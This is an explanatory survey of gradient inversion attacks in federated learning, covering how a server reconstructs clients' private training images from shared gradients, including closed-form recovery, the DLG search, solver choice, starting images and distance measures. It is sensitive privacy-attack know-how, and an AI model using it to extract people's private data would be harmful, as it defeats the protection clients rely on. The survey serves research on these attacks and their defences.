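# Convergence speed and reconstruction accuracy of optimisation-based gradient inversion attacks

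## How an image is recovered by matching gradients

A gradient inversion attack recovers training data from the gradient a neural network produced on that data. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the network, giving the rate at which the training error, or loss, changes as that weight changes. Training repeatedly computes the gradient and uses it to adjust the weights. In some systems, the people who hold the data compute the gradient and share only that, believing it reveals little about the data.

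In an optimisation-based attack, the attacker starts from a random image, called the dummy image, and changes its pixels until its gradient is close to the one received. This is called gradient matching. A run can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of steps, and the resulting image may be nearly perfect, vaguely right or plain noise. If the result is bad, either the optimisation did not find the original image or the gradient did not determine it, and these two causes are easy to confuse.

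### The setting

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning as a way to train a shared model on data that stays on phones and other devices. A server sends the current weights to a number of clients, each client computes an update on its own data, and the server averages the updates. In the simplest version, FedSGD, each client computes one gradient over its local data and sends it to the server. In FedAvg, each client takes several training steps before sending an update, so the server receives only the total change in the weights. FedAvg suits slow connections because it needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication in the paper's experiments. For an attacker, though, the simplest case is FedSGD with a single image, because the server then holds the exact gradient of that image, called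 the target gradient.

McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the raw data and will generally contain much less. This does not establish how much less, and they conceded in a footnote that attacks on the summed gradients of an image network were still possible.

The usual attacker is an honest-but-curious server. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) defines this as a server that may store and process each client's update separately, but may not alter the network's architecture or send out doctored weights. The server knows the weights, the loss function and the target gradient. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several families of attack and judged the optimisation-based ones the most practical because they need only this information, but called their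 performance unsatisfactory.

### Recovery by division

For some networks no search is necessary. In a fully connected layer every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias: $z_j = W_j x + b_j$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}\,x^\top, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial b_j} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_j}.$$

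The weight gradient is the input multiplied by the bias gradient, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input. In *R-GAP*, Zhu and Blaschko (2020) credit this result to Le Trieu Phong and colleagues.

Suppose a picture has two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, and the model has a single output with weights 1 and 0.5 and bias 0.1. The output is 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.7. If the correct answer is 1 and the loss is half the squared difference, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The client sends a weight gradient of (−0.06, −0.24) and a bias gradient of −0.3. The server divides the weight gradient by the bias gradient and recovers the pixels, 0.2 and 0.8, without needing the weights or the correct answer.

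The division fails where the bias gradient is zero, for instance at a ReLU unit (one that outputs zero whenever its input is negative) that the image did not activate. The attacker can instead use any other output of the layer whose bias gradient is non-zero, and can average the recovered copies when the gradients are noisy. Geiping and colleagues proved more generally that one layer with a bias is enough to recover the network's input, provided that only fully connected layers come before it and that at least one derivative at each layer's output is non-zero.

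If the client averages its gradient over several images, the same division returns a weighted mixture of them (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *No More Guessing*). To separate the images, Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, use prior knowledge of the subspace in which a layer's inputs lie. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, use closed-form recovery to reconstruct 94 to 100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128 while only observing an honestly trained network.

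Most image classifiers, however, begin with convolutional layers. A convolution slides one small grid of weights, the kernel, across the whole picture. A 3 × 3 kernel on a 32 × 32 grey image produces 1,024 outputs from the same nine weights, if padding preserves the image size. The client sends nine numbers for that kernel, each a sum of 1,024 products of a pixel and an output's derivative, and the bias gradient is the sum of the 1,024 derivatives. Dividing a weight's gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives a weighted average of pixels from all over the picture. In effect, the layer treats one image as a batch of 1,024 overlapping patches. Each extra kernel adds equations, but it also adds 1,024 unknown derivatives, which depend on the image through every later layer. A fully connected layer at the end of the network does not help much, because the same division there gives the features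 that enter that layer rather than the pixels.

Zhu and Blaschko found a closed-form method for recovering the input to some convolutional networks. It starts at the last layer and works backwards, solving a system of linear equations for each layer's input. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the method works only on one image at a time and only when every layer provides enough independent equations. Otherwise, the attacker has to search for the image.

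### The search

Zhu, Liu and Han (2019), in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, turned the search into a stand-alone attack, usually abbreviated DLG. It runs as follows.

1. The attacker fills a dummy image $x'$ and a dummy label $y'$ with random Gaussian noise. The label is a vector with one entry per class, which a softmax function turns into probabilities, so that it can change smoothly like the pixels.
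2. The attacker feeds the dummy image through the network with its current weights $W$, computes the loss against the dummy label, and takes the gradient with respect to the weights. This is the dummy gradient, $\nabla W'$.
3. The attacker computes the squared distance between the dummy gradient and the target gradient, summed over all weights: $D = \lVert \nabla W' - \nabla W \rVert^2$.
4. The attacker differentiates $D$ with respect to the pixels and the label, changes both so as to reduce $D$, and goes back to step 2.

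This works like ordinary training, except that the optimiser updates the data while the weights stay fixed. Step 4 takes extra computation because $D$ already contains a derivative, so differentiating it requires second derivatives of the network.

The two-pixel example can show one turn of the loop, assuming for simplicity that the correct answer is known. The attack starts from a dummy image of (0.5, 0.5). The output is 0.85 and its derivative is −0.15, so the dummy gradient is (−0.075, −0.075) for the weights and −0.15 for the bias. Its squared distance from the target gradient is 0.050. The derivatives of that squared distance with respect to the two pixels are about 0.45 and 0.18. Subtracting half of each derivative from its pixel moves the dummy image to (0.27, 0.41) and reduces the squared distance to 0.022.

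The second pixel has moved the wrong way, from 0.5 to 0.41, when its true value is 0.8. The step still reduced the distance between the gradients, which is the only measure the attacker has. It also reduced the average pixel error, but it shows how loosely the two can be related. A second step reduces the distance to 0.011 and changes the image to (0.36, 0.49), and this time the first pixel moves away from its true value. Division would have solved this example directly, but in a convolutional network thousands of pixels are coupled in this way and the attacker can't use division.

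Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-100) and faces (LFW). They allowed 1,200 iterations of L-BFGS, a solver that estimates curvature from its recent steps. Digits on a clean background were the easiest to recover, and faces took more iterations. On all four datasets they reported a mean squared error below 0.03, compared with more than 0.2 for an earlier attack that used a generative network, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

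Zhu and colleagues ran their early experiments under favourable conditions. The networks had random, untrained weights. The researchers replaced ReLU units, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the kink, with smooth sigmoid functions. They also removed the strides, the jumps by which a kernel skips positions. They said they made both changes because the model had to be twice differentiable, though strides affect the number of outputs rather than the smoothness. Accounts of the network itself differ. Zhu and colleagues name ResNet-56, a deep design, while Geiping and colleagues write that the successful experiments used a four-layer convolutional network with a large fully connected layer, and that the earlier paper gave no tangible results for deeper networks. Zhu and colleagues report that the attack worked only up to a resolution of 64 × 64 pixels and for batches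 of at most eight images.

The loop is still used beyond those conditions. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still defines the attack as minimising the same squared distance. Guo and colleagues give a general form in which the attacker first infers the label from the gradient and then optimises only the image. The objective may use a different distance, such as the angle between the two gradients, and may include an image prior, a term that favours natural-looking pictures regardless of the gradient.

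### Measuring the error

Mean squared error is the average, over all pixels, of the squared difference between the reconstruction and the true image. Most later work converts it into a peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}},$$

where MAX is the largest value that a pixel can take. Higher is better, and each tenfold cut in the error adds 10 dB. On a scale from 0 to 1 the conversion gives these values:

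| Mean squared error | PSNR | Root-mean-square pixel error | Where the value occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7 dB | 0.45 | the older attack did worse than this in the tests of Zhu and colleagues |
| 0.03 | 15 dB | 0.17 | DLG did better than this in the same tests |
| 0.01 | 20 dB | 0.10 | |
| 0.0001 | 40 dB | 0.01 | the eye can no longer see a difference, according to Zhu and Blaschko |

An image recovered with an error just below 0.03 would be visibly damaged, so that figure alone does not support the claim of "pixel-wise accurate" recovery. Geiping and colleagues provide better evidence. They ran the same objective and solver on the small sigmoid network with untrained weights, and the mean PSNR was 46 dB over 100 CIFAR-10 images, with up to 16 restarts for each. The attack did achieve near-exact recovery in that setting, but not uniformly, as the standard deviation was almost 13 dB.

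PSNR compares pixels one by one and ignores how they hang together. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004), in *Image Quality Assessment*, proposed the structural similarity index, SSIM, as an alternative. For two small windows $x$ and $y$, taken from the same place in the two images, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + C_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C_2)},$$

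where $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ the covariance, and the constants $C$ prevent division by very small numbers. The score for an image is the average over all windows. Identical images score 1.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS, a distance between two images, so lower is better. It was developed because blurring an image greatly changes how it looks but produces little squared error. LPIPS passes both images through a network such as AlexNet or VGG, normalises the activations at each position, scales each channel by a learned weight, and takes the squared difference. It then averages over positions and sums over layers. Network features match human judgements better than squared error or SSIM does, but still only roughly. When people chose which of two distorted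 patches was closer to an original, squared error and SSIM each matched their choices about 63% of the time, and plain network features 67 to 69%. People agreed with one another 74% of the time.

The choice of quality measure can reverse the ranking of reconstructions. Geiping and colleagues' attack achieved a mean peak signal-to-noise ratio of about 20 dB on an untrained ResNet and 14 dB on a trained one, but they found that the images from the trained network looked better.

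PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS can only be calculated with the true image, which a real attacker does not have. Diana and colleagues stress that an experimenter can therefore use these scores to measure success, but an attacker cannot confirm that any particular reconstruction is right. During a run, the attacker can watch only the gradient distance and the dummy image.

### How a run ends

In *Dropout is NOT All You Need to Prevent Gradient Leakage* (2022), a run stops when the reconstruction loss falls below 0.00001, when the loss has not decreased for 4,000 iterations, or when it reaches 20,000 iterations.

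A run that hits its iteration cap while the distance between the gradients is still falling has stopped too early. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* (2023) gives a cap of 300 rounds as an example, while *Deep Leakage with Generative Flow Matching Denoiser* (2026) lists 500 iterations for some attacks and 20,000 to 30,000 for its own. A failure after 300 iterations is therefore very weak evidence that the gradient does not contain the image.

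A search stalls when the distance between the gradients almost stops falling while they still differ. If the client sent its exact gradient and the attacker has the right label, the true image gives a distance of zero, so a run that stalls well above zero has not found it. *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (2022) describes DLG as highly accurate in some cases but prone to failure with other images or architectures. *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports runs that recovered the correct label but none of the image.

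Zhu and Blaschko report a clear case of DLG's search failing even though the gradient held enough information to recover the image. On a small network called LeNet, with Leaky ReLU units in place of sigmoids, DLG ended with a mean squared error of 0.052, or about 13 dB. Their closed-form method used the same gradients and weights and reduced the error to 0.00000000015. Image errors alone cannot show whether the DLG runs stalled or ran out of iterations, but slow progress from a bad start does not fully explain the failure, because starting the search from the closed-form answer raised the error to 0.00048.

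The last possibility is that the gradients match and the image is wrong. Zhu and Blaschko constructed such images and named them twin data. Consider a two-class network with ReLU units and no biases, and let $\mu$ be its output, counted as positive when the classification is correct. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-\mu})$, multiplying all pixels by a factor $c$ multiplies the output by $c$, and the whole gradient stays the same if

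$$\frac{c}{1+e^{c\mu}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{\mu}}.$$

One solution is $c = 1$, the true image. For $\mu = 3$, where the network is about 95% confident, $c \approx 0.11$ is also a solution, so the same picture at 11% of its brightness produces exactly the same gradient in every layer. When Zhu and Blaschko started DLG close to a twin, meaning a different image with the same gradient, it converged to the twin. The attacker might still recognise the subject of such a dark copy, though any noise left over from the search stands out strongly against it.

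In a more extreme case, a network fits its training data so well that the gradient is zero for many different inputs. Geiping and colleagues note that no method could then tell those inputs apart by their gradients, but that exact zeros are rare in practice. Once a run has matched the gradient with a wrong image, further iterations will not correct it. Restarts may produce other candidates, but choosing among them requires information from outside the gradient. The gradient distance does not reveal the error either. *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats* counts an attack as successful once this distance falls below a threshold, so a wrong image with a matching gradient would count as a success.

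## Solvers, starting images and the cost of a run

A failed run is evidence about the gradient only if the search had a reasonable chance of finding the image. That chance depends on the solver, the starting image and the number of iterations the attacker can run.

### What one iteration computes

Each iteration of the search differentiates twice, first with respect to the weights to get the dummy gradient, and then with respect to the pixels. *A Survey on Gradient Inversion* (2022) calls the second step "another backward propagation".

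Write $g(x')$ for the dummy gradient, $g^*$ for the target gradient and $r = g(x') - g^*$ for the difference between them. For the squared distance $D$, the second differentiation gives

$$\nabla_{x'} D = 2J^\top r,$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the rate at which each entry of the gradient changes with each pixel. For a network with a million weights and a 32 × 32 colour image, $J$ has about three billion entries. The attacker never has to write it out, because $J^\top r$ is also the derivative of a single number, the dot product of $g(x')$ and $r$, if one treats $r$ as a constant. One more backward pass produces it. That pass runs back through the first backward pass as well as the forward one, hence the name double backpropagation, and the software has to keep the intermediate results of both in memory.

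Geiping and colleagues estimate that each iteration takes roughly twice as much computation as an ordinary training step on the same batch. A run of 24,000 iterations therefore takes about as much computation as 48,000 training steps to invert a gradient that the client computed once. They assume that the attacker has enough computing power for this, since a server may have far more than a client.

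### How ReLU disrupts the search

Because the second pass differentiates a derivative, the shape of the activation function matters more to the attacker than it does in training. Take one unit with input $z = w \cdot x + b$ and activation $\sigma(z)$, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. The gradient for the unit's $i$-th weight is $e\,\sigma'(z)\,x_i$. When pixel $j$ changes, this entry changes at the rate

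$$e\,\sigma'(z)\,[i=j] \;+\; e\,\sigma''(z)\,w_j x_i \;+\; \frac{\partial e}{\partial x_j}\,\sigma'(z)\,x_i .$$

The first term comes from the pixel appearing in the gradient itself, the middle term from the pixel changing the unit's slope, and the last from the pixel affecting the later layers. For a ReLU, the middle term is zero away from the kink because the second derivative is zero there. If the unit is off, the slope is also zero, so all three terms vanish.

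A one-pixel example shows the effect. Let the unit's input be $x - 0.5$, let $e$ be 1, and let the true pixel be 0.8. The true pixel switches the ReLU on, so the client sends a weight gradient of 0.8 and a bias gradient of 1. If the dummy pixel is 0.4, the unit is off and both dummy gradients are zero. The squared distance is 1.64 for every dummy pixel below 0.5, so its derivative there is zero and the search doesn't move. Just above 0.5, the distance drops to 0.09. With a sigmoid in place of the ReLU, the derivative at 0.4 is about −0.05, which is small but negative, so the search makes the pixel brighter.

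When some units in a real network are inactive, the others usually still provide a direction for updating the image. The attacker loses only the inactive units' contribution, but the objective can also jump when a step switches a unit on or off.

An attack can fail because the gradient lacks the information needed to reconstruct the image or because the solver does not find the image, and the literature mixes these two failures. In *A Framework for Evaluating Gradient Leakage Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wei and colleagues blame missing information. They conclude that ReLU "naturally prevents" full reconstruction because an inactive ReLU unit passes back a zero gradient. Leaky ReLU restores that information by keeping a small slope for negative inputs, but it still has a kink, which may hinder the solver. Zhu and Blaschko found that DLG's search failed on a LeNet with Leaky ReLU even though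 the gradient held enough information. With sigmoids in the same network, DLG's mean squared error was over a million times smaller, at 0.000000037. They attribute the difference to the conditioning of the layers' equations rather than to the kink, so the experiment does not show how much the kink contributes to the failure. Plain ReLU does not block recovery altogether, since Geiping and colleagues obtained recognisable images from ReLU networks after changing the solver and the distance function.

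### L-BFGS and Adam

Plain gradient descent uses the slope of the objective but not its curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes, so it can't calculate how far to step. L-BFGS estimates the curvature from the change in slope over each of its last several steps. For example, if the slope along some direction falls from 8 to 6 while the image moves by 0.1, the curvature is about 20, and the slope should reach zero after a further 0.3. L-BFGS makes the same calculation in many dimensions.

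PyTorch's *LBFGS* needs a lot of memory, according to its documentation, because it stores 100 past updates by default. Each update is as large as the set of variables being optimised, which is the whole network in ordinary training but only the image's pixels in gradient inversion. The history therefore takes little more than a megabyte for one 32 × 32 colour image and about 60 megabytes for a 224 × 224 image, so its memory use does not limit L-BFGS in attacks on single images.

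The need for a smooth objective limits L-BFGS more seriously. The slope of the attack's objective contains second derivatives of the network, so estimating the objective's curvature involves third derivatives. Geiping and colleagues point out that these higher derivatives are discontinuous in ReLU networks. If a step crosses a discontinuity, the change in slope that L-BFGS records includes the jump, and the resulting estimate may not match the curvature on either side. *Beyond Gradients* (2022) reports that L-BFGS fails to converge, and produces no reconstruction, except on small images and very shallow models. It likewise attributes the failure to the uninformative second derivative of ReLU.

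Geiping and colleagues replaced L-BFGS with Adam, a solver that keeps a running average of each pixel's derivative and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. They gave Adam only the sign of each derivative, an idea they took from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The square of a sign is 1, so the division has almost no effect and each pixel moves in proportion to the running average of its signs. A pixel whose sign stays positive moves by the full step, and one whose sign is positive three quarters of the time moves by about half a step. A jump in the size of a derivative has no effect unless the sign also changes, which may be why the method works better with ReLU.

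Signed steps have a drawback near the solution. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), a paper on adversarial examples, rewrites a signed step of length $\alpha$ as gradient descent with step size $\alpha/|g_i|$ for pixel $i$, where $g_i$ is that pixel's derivative. As the derivative approaches zero, this effective step size grows without limit and the image fluctuates around the optimum. To fix this, the paper proposes a step size that can only shrink. Geiping and colleagues also reduced the step size during the run, and Adam's averaging helps because alternating signs nearly cancel.

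Which solver wins depends on the network. Geiping and colleagues found L-BFGS far better on a small smooth network and their own attack far better on ResNets, but they changed the distance along with the solver, so the solver cannot take all the credit. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, preferred L-BFGS to Adam in a direct test on faces. They also compared complete attacks on four datasets. These are their results for CIFAR-10:

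| Attack | Mean iterations | Success rate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLG: L-BFGS from noise | 114.5 | 75.4% | 0.00025 |
| Wei and colleagues: L-BFGS from a repeated pattern | 28.3 | 97.3% | 0.00022 |
| Geiping and colleagues: signed gradients | 6,725 | 95.8% | 0.00022 |

The iteration counts and errors cover successful runs only. The attacks' final images in those runs are almost equally accurate, so the choice of attack mainly affected how often the search succeeded and how long it took. Wei and colleagues believed that ReLU blocks full recovery, so they probably obtained these success rates on networks with smoother activations, which favour L-BFGS.

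### Iteration budgets

Published attacks typically allow L-BFGS a few hundred to about 1,200 iterations and Adam many thousands. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Privacy Defenses in Federated Learning via Generative Gradient Leakage*, gave each solver its customary budget when they re-ran older attacks. The numbers suggest that L-BFGS is 20 times cheaper or more, but an "iteration" need not mean the same thing for both. In PyTorch, one call to L-BFGS performs up to 20 inner iterations and evaluates the objective up to 25 times by default, while an ordinary Adam step evaluates it once. Zhu and colleagues list a maximum of 20 iterations as a setting of their solver, separately from their total of 1,200, which suggests that they were counting calls. If Li and colleagues did the same, the budgets were close:

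| Images | Solver | Stated iterations | Evaluations of the objective, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces, 32 × 32 | L-BFGS | 300 | 7,500 |
| CelebA faces, 32 × 32 | Adam | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | L-BFGS | 1,200 | 30,000 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | Adam | 24,000 | 24,000 |

The same conversion affects the comparison by Wei and colleagues. Starting from noise, L-BFGS needed 59 times fewer iterations than signed gradients on CIFAR-10. If each L-BFGS iteration was a full PyTorch call, that advantage shrinks to a factor of two or three. L-BFGS also failed more often.

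Adam does not always need such large budgets either. Geiping and colleagues called their 24,000 iterations conservative, with a relatively small step size, and said that larger steps and smarter step-size rules can succeed within several hundred iterations. They gave no measurements for this in the paper's main text, so it is unclear which networks and images it applies to. Tuning adds further iterations. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) put a single attack at around 10,000 iterations and an attack with a search for good settings at around 100,000.

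A fair test would give each solver the same computing time and then compare the images. *FEDLAD* (Baglin, Zhu and Hadfield, 2024) comes closer to this than most papers because it reports running time and memory, but it ran every attack for 50 iterations. On batches of eight CIFAR-10 images, the Adam-based attack of Geiping and colleagues reached 5.8 dB, against 9.2 dB for DLG and 20.2 dB for GradInversion, a later attack run here with L-BFGS. Geiping and colleagues had allowed their attack about 500 times as many iterations, and if the L-BFGS attacks used PyTorch's defaults, each of their 50 iterations could contain up to 20 inner ones. The Adam attack's low score is therefore weak evidence that it cannot recover these images.

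*An automatic-differentiation framework for time-lapse electrical resistivity tomography inversion of hydrologic dynamics* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison of solvers on a related problem in geophysics, mapping underground water by matching simulated electrical measurements to real ones. A bounded version of L-BFGS reduced the objective to 3.91 in 17 minutes, while Adam reduced it only to 5.07 in 32 minutes. L-BFGS suits this problem because, as in gradient matching, the solver works with exact derivatives of a fixed objective rather than with random samples of data. But the problem has no ReLU units, so the result is mainly relevant to attacks on smooth networks.

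### The starting image

Wei and colleagues tested several alternatives to DLG's Gaussian noise that need no knowledge of the client's data. In a patterned start, the attacker fills a small part of the image, such as a quarter, with noise and copies that part across the rest. Other starts are uniformly dark, light, red, green or blue. For reference, they also started from a training image of the same class as the private one, which an ordinary attacker may not have. Each cell gives the mean number of L-BFGS iterations, with the success rate in brackets.

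| Starting image | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | LFW faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 91 (87%) | 125 (100%) | 71 (86%) |
| Pattern, 2 × 2 | 28 (97%) | 62 (98%) | 25 (100%) |
| Pattern, 4 × 4 | 25 (98%) | 57 (99.5%) | 19 (99.7%) |
| Dark | 34 (99%) | 58 (100%) | 34 (100%) |
| Light | 52 (100%) | 65 (100%) | 51 (100%) |
| Red | 36 (99%) | 59 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| Green | 78 (96%) | 61 (88%) | 28 (100%) |
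| Blue | 79 (96%) | 62 (100%) | 42 (100%) |
| Image of the same class | 23 (100%) | 35 (100%) | 13 (100%) |

Starting from a patterned image cut the number of iterations by a factor of two to four, and on CIFAR-10 it worked almost as well as starting from an image of the right class. The gain in success rate is less certain because the paper's results for noise starts differ between tables. For CIFAR-10, another table gives 115 iterations and 75% success from noise. For CIFAR-100, one table gives 100% success from noise and another gives 85%.

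The gain from patterned starts also depends on when the attacker stops. With a cap of 100 iterations on CIFAR-100, attacks succeeded 98% of the time from patterned starts and 23% from noise. Raising the cap to 300 left the patterned rate unchanged but increased the noise rate to 85%, so most of the noise runs that failed at 100 iterations were just slow to converge.

Wei and colleagues motivate the choice of starting image with a standard result on gradient descent. After $T$ steps, the objective exceeds its minimum by at most $2L\lVert x_0 - x^* \rVert^2 / T$, where $x_0$ is the starting image, $x^*$ is the solution and $L$ bounds how fast the slope can change. Under this bound, halving the distance to the solution cuts the required number of steps to a quarter. The result assumes a convex objective, one with a single valley. The attack's objective is not convex, although Wei and colleagues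 say it generally is. A dark twin image and the original can both match the gradient exactly while images of intermediate brightness do not, which is impossible for a convex function. Even with a convex objective, the bound would not explain why patterned starting images help. Copying a patch of noise across the image gives each pixel the same distribution as ordinary noise does, so the expected squared distance to the true image is unchanged. The benefit of patterns is an experimental finding that still lacks a good explanation.

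A more informed starting image can save more iterations. When Zhu and Blaschko started DLG from the output of their closed-form method on the sigmoid LeNet, it needed only 8% of the usual iterations and ended with an error of about 0.000001. This is higher than the error of a full DLG run, but neither error is visible. *Gradient Inversion Transcript* (2025) reports faster convergence and a better final result when the search starts from an image that a trained generator produced from the leaked gradient. In both cases the attacker does much of the work before the first iteration, and a fair count of the computation would include that work.

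### Seeds and restarts

Runs differ even with the same kind of starting image. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024) states that the speed and probability of convergence depend heavily on the random seed, the number that fixes the initial noise. Wei and colleagues attacked 100 images per dataset with ten seeds each. On CIFAR-10, successful runs took 67 to 272 iterations when started from noise and 17 to 86 when started from a pattern. These ranges include differences between images as well as between seeds, so they overstate the effect of the seed alone.

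The seed matters because the objective has more than one local minimum, and the search can end in a different one depending on where it starts. Twin images are one source of extra minima. Zhu and Blaschko argue that noise tends to produce a network output closer to that of the dark twin than to that of the real image, particularly after some training, so a search that starts from noise drifts towards the twin. In a ReLU network, different starting images also activate different units, and the search may never reach the combination that the true image activates.

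The usual remedy for a failed run is to restart. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. At 75% per run, two runs give a 94% chance of success. At 10% per run, the 16 restarts that Geiping and colleagues allowed L-BFGS give 81%. Real figures may be lower because some images may fail from every start. Restarting also cannot help if the gradient does not determine the image.

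Computation grows in proportion to the number of runs. Li and colleagues ran each of the older attacks four times because the results varied so much with the seed. For Adam on ImageNet, this comes to 96,000 iterations per image, or nearly 200,000 training steps by Geiping and colleagues' estimate. Li and colleagues kept the run with the lowest loss, which is all a real attacker could do, but the lowest loss does not guarantee the best picture. When they mapped the objective around one of their own solutions, the image with the smallest gradient mismatch was not the one that looked most like the original.

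Wider networks, which have more channels per layer, give better reconstructions on average, but the results vary more between runs. When Geiping and colleagues increased the width of a ResNet-18 from 16 to 128 channels, the mean quality over ten images rose from 19.0 to 22.9 dB, and the typical spread between repeated runs rose from 2.8 to 6.8 dB. They concluded that a wider network takes more computation to attack but gives the client no more security.

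GradInversion optimises several seeds at once and pulls them towards a common image. *See through Gradients* (2021), which introduced the attack, found that pulling them towards their simple average improved the result, and that aligning the images first worked better still. Baglin and colleagues used six seeds and note that the computation grows with the number of seeds, so extra seeds add computation, as restarts do.

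An attack can also use a solver that doesn't follow derivatives. Li and colleagues searched over the inputs of an image generator rather than over pixels, and compared Adam with CMA-ES, a method that samples many candidates and shifts its sampling towards the better ones. On faces, Adam scored higher, with 13.7 dB against 11.5. On ImageNet, Adam averaged 2.4 dB with a standard deviation of 1.4 across repeated runs, while CMA-ES averaged 5.7 dB with a deviation of 0.2. Both ImageNet scores indicate very poor pixel-by-pixel copies, though the CMA-ES images resembled the originals. The runs also weren't matched for computation. Adam made 2,500 updates and CMA-ES made 800, but each CMA-ES update evaluates a whole set of candidates, without needing the second backward pass.

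### Numerical precision

A search can also stall because rounding erases small differences in the attack's objective. *Frugality in second-order optimization* (2025) gives the relative rounding error of a single operation as about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision, the usual format for neural networks, and about $10^{-16}$ in double precision. Valadi and colleagues found that for YOLOv8-nano, a small object-detection network, the objective varied by only about $10^{-10}$ along a straight path from an uninformed starting image to the true image.

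They measured mismatch as one minus the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. When the cosine is close to 1, a change of $10^{-10}$ is hundreds of times smaller than the rounding error in single precision, so the computed objective can look flat even where the exact one decreases towards the image. In double precision the same change is about a million times larger than the rounding error. Valadi and colleagues report that attacks on this network fail spuriously in single precision and need double, which takes twice the memory per number. In double precision they could reconstruct images from YOLOv8-nano, but only when the client computed its gradient with the network in inference mode, the setting normally used for prediction.

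Rounding in the attacker's arithmetic is separate from rounding in the gradients the client sends, so an attacker can receive a coarse gradient and still run the search in double precision. Zhu and colleagues found that DLG still worked when the client shared its gradients in half precision.

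## Measuring the distance between two gradients

Comparisons between solvers often also vary the formula that reduces the mismatch between two gradients to a single number. DLG uses the squared Euclidean distance, while many later attacks use the cosine distance. The formula determines which images count as good matches, so it affects both the path of the search and the images it can end on.

### Length and direction

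For a dummy gradient $g$ and a target gradient $g^*$, the squared Euclidean distance $D_E$ and the cosine distance $D_C$ are

$$D_E = \lVert g - g^* \rVert^2, \qquad D_C = 1 - \frac{\langle g, g^* \rangle}{\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g^* \rVert}.$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. $D_C$ is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

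Suppose the target gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the attacker is comparing two dummy images. Image A's gradient points in the right direction but is twice as long as the target, while image B's has the right length but points in a slightly wrong direction.

| Dummy image | Gradient | $D_E$ | $D_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 8) | 25 | 0 |
| B | (4, 3) | 2 | 0.04 |

By the Euclidean distance B is much the better match, and by the cosine distance A is perfect. The two distances are related by

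$$D_E = (\lVert g \rVert - \lVert g^* \rVert)^2 + 2\,\lVert g \rVert\,\lVert g^* \rVert\, D_C,$$

so the Euclidean distance penalises errors in both length and direction, and the cosine distance only errors in direction. If the attacker first rescales both gradients to length 1, $D_E$ is simply twice $D_C$.

Geiping and colleagues proposed ignoring the gradient's magnitude because, in their view, it only reflects how well the network already fits the image. They argue that the direction is more informative because the angle between two images' gradients measures how a training step on one image changes the network's prediction for the other. *TS-Inverse* (2025), which attacks networks that forecast time series, instead calls matching the magnitudes essential. In its experiments, the sum of absolute differences gave better reconstructions than the cosine distance, with or without a Euclidean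 term.

A gradient's length can carry information about the image. In the bias-free ReLU network that Zhu and Blaschko used to construct twin data, multiplying every pixel by the same positive factor changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Among these rescaled copies, the Euclidean distance is zero only for the true image and its dark twin, whereas the cosine distance is zero for all of them, so an attacker who uses the cosine distance can't recover the brightness. Adding total variation, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, would favour ever darker copies. Biases break this exact symmetry in most real networks, but the example shows that an attacker who uses the cosine distance can discard information that the client sent.

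### Why gradients shrink during training

For a two-class network with the logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to the output $\mu$ is $-1/(1+e^{\mu})$. By the chain rule, every entry of the gradient contains this factor. Its size is 0.5 when the network gives both classes equal probability ($\mu = 0$), 0.047 when it is 95% confident in the correct class ($\mu = 3$) and 0.0025 when it is 99.8% confident ($\mu = 6$). Training makes the network more confident on images like those in the training set, so their gradients get shorter. Other factors in the gradient also change, so its length is not exactly proportional to this one, but Geiping and colleagues found much smaller gradients in trained networks.

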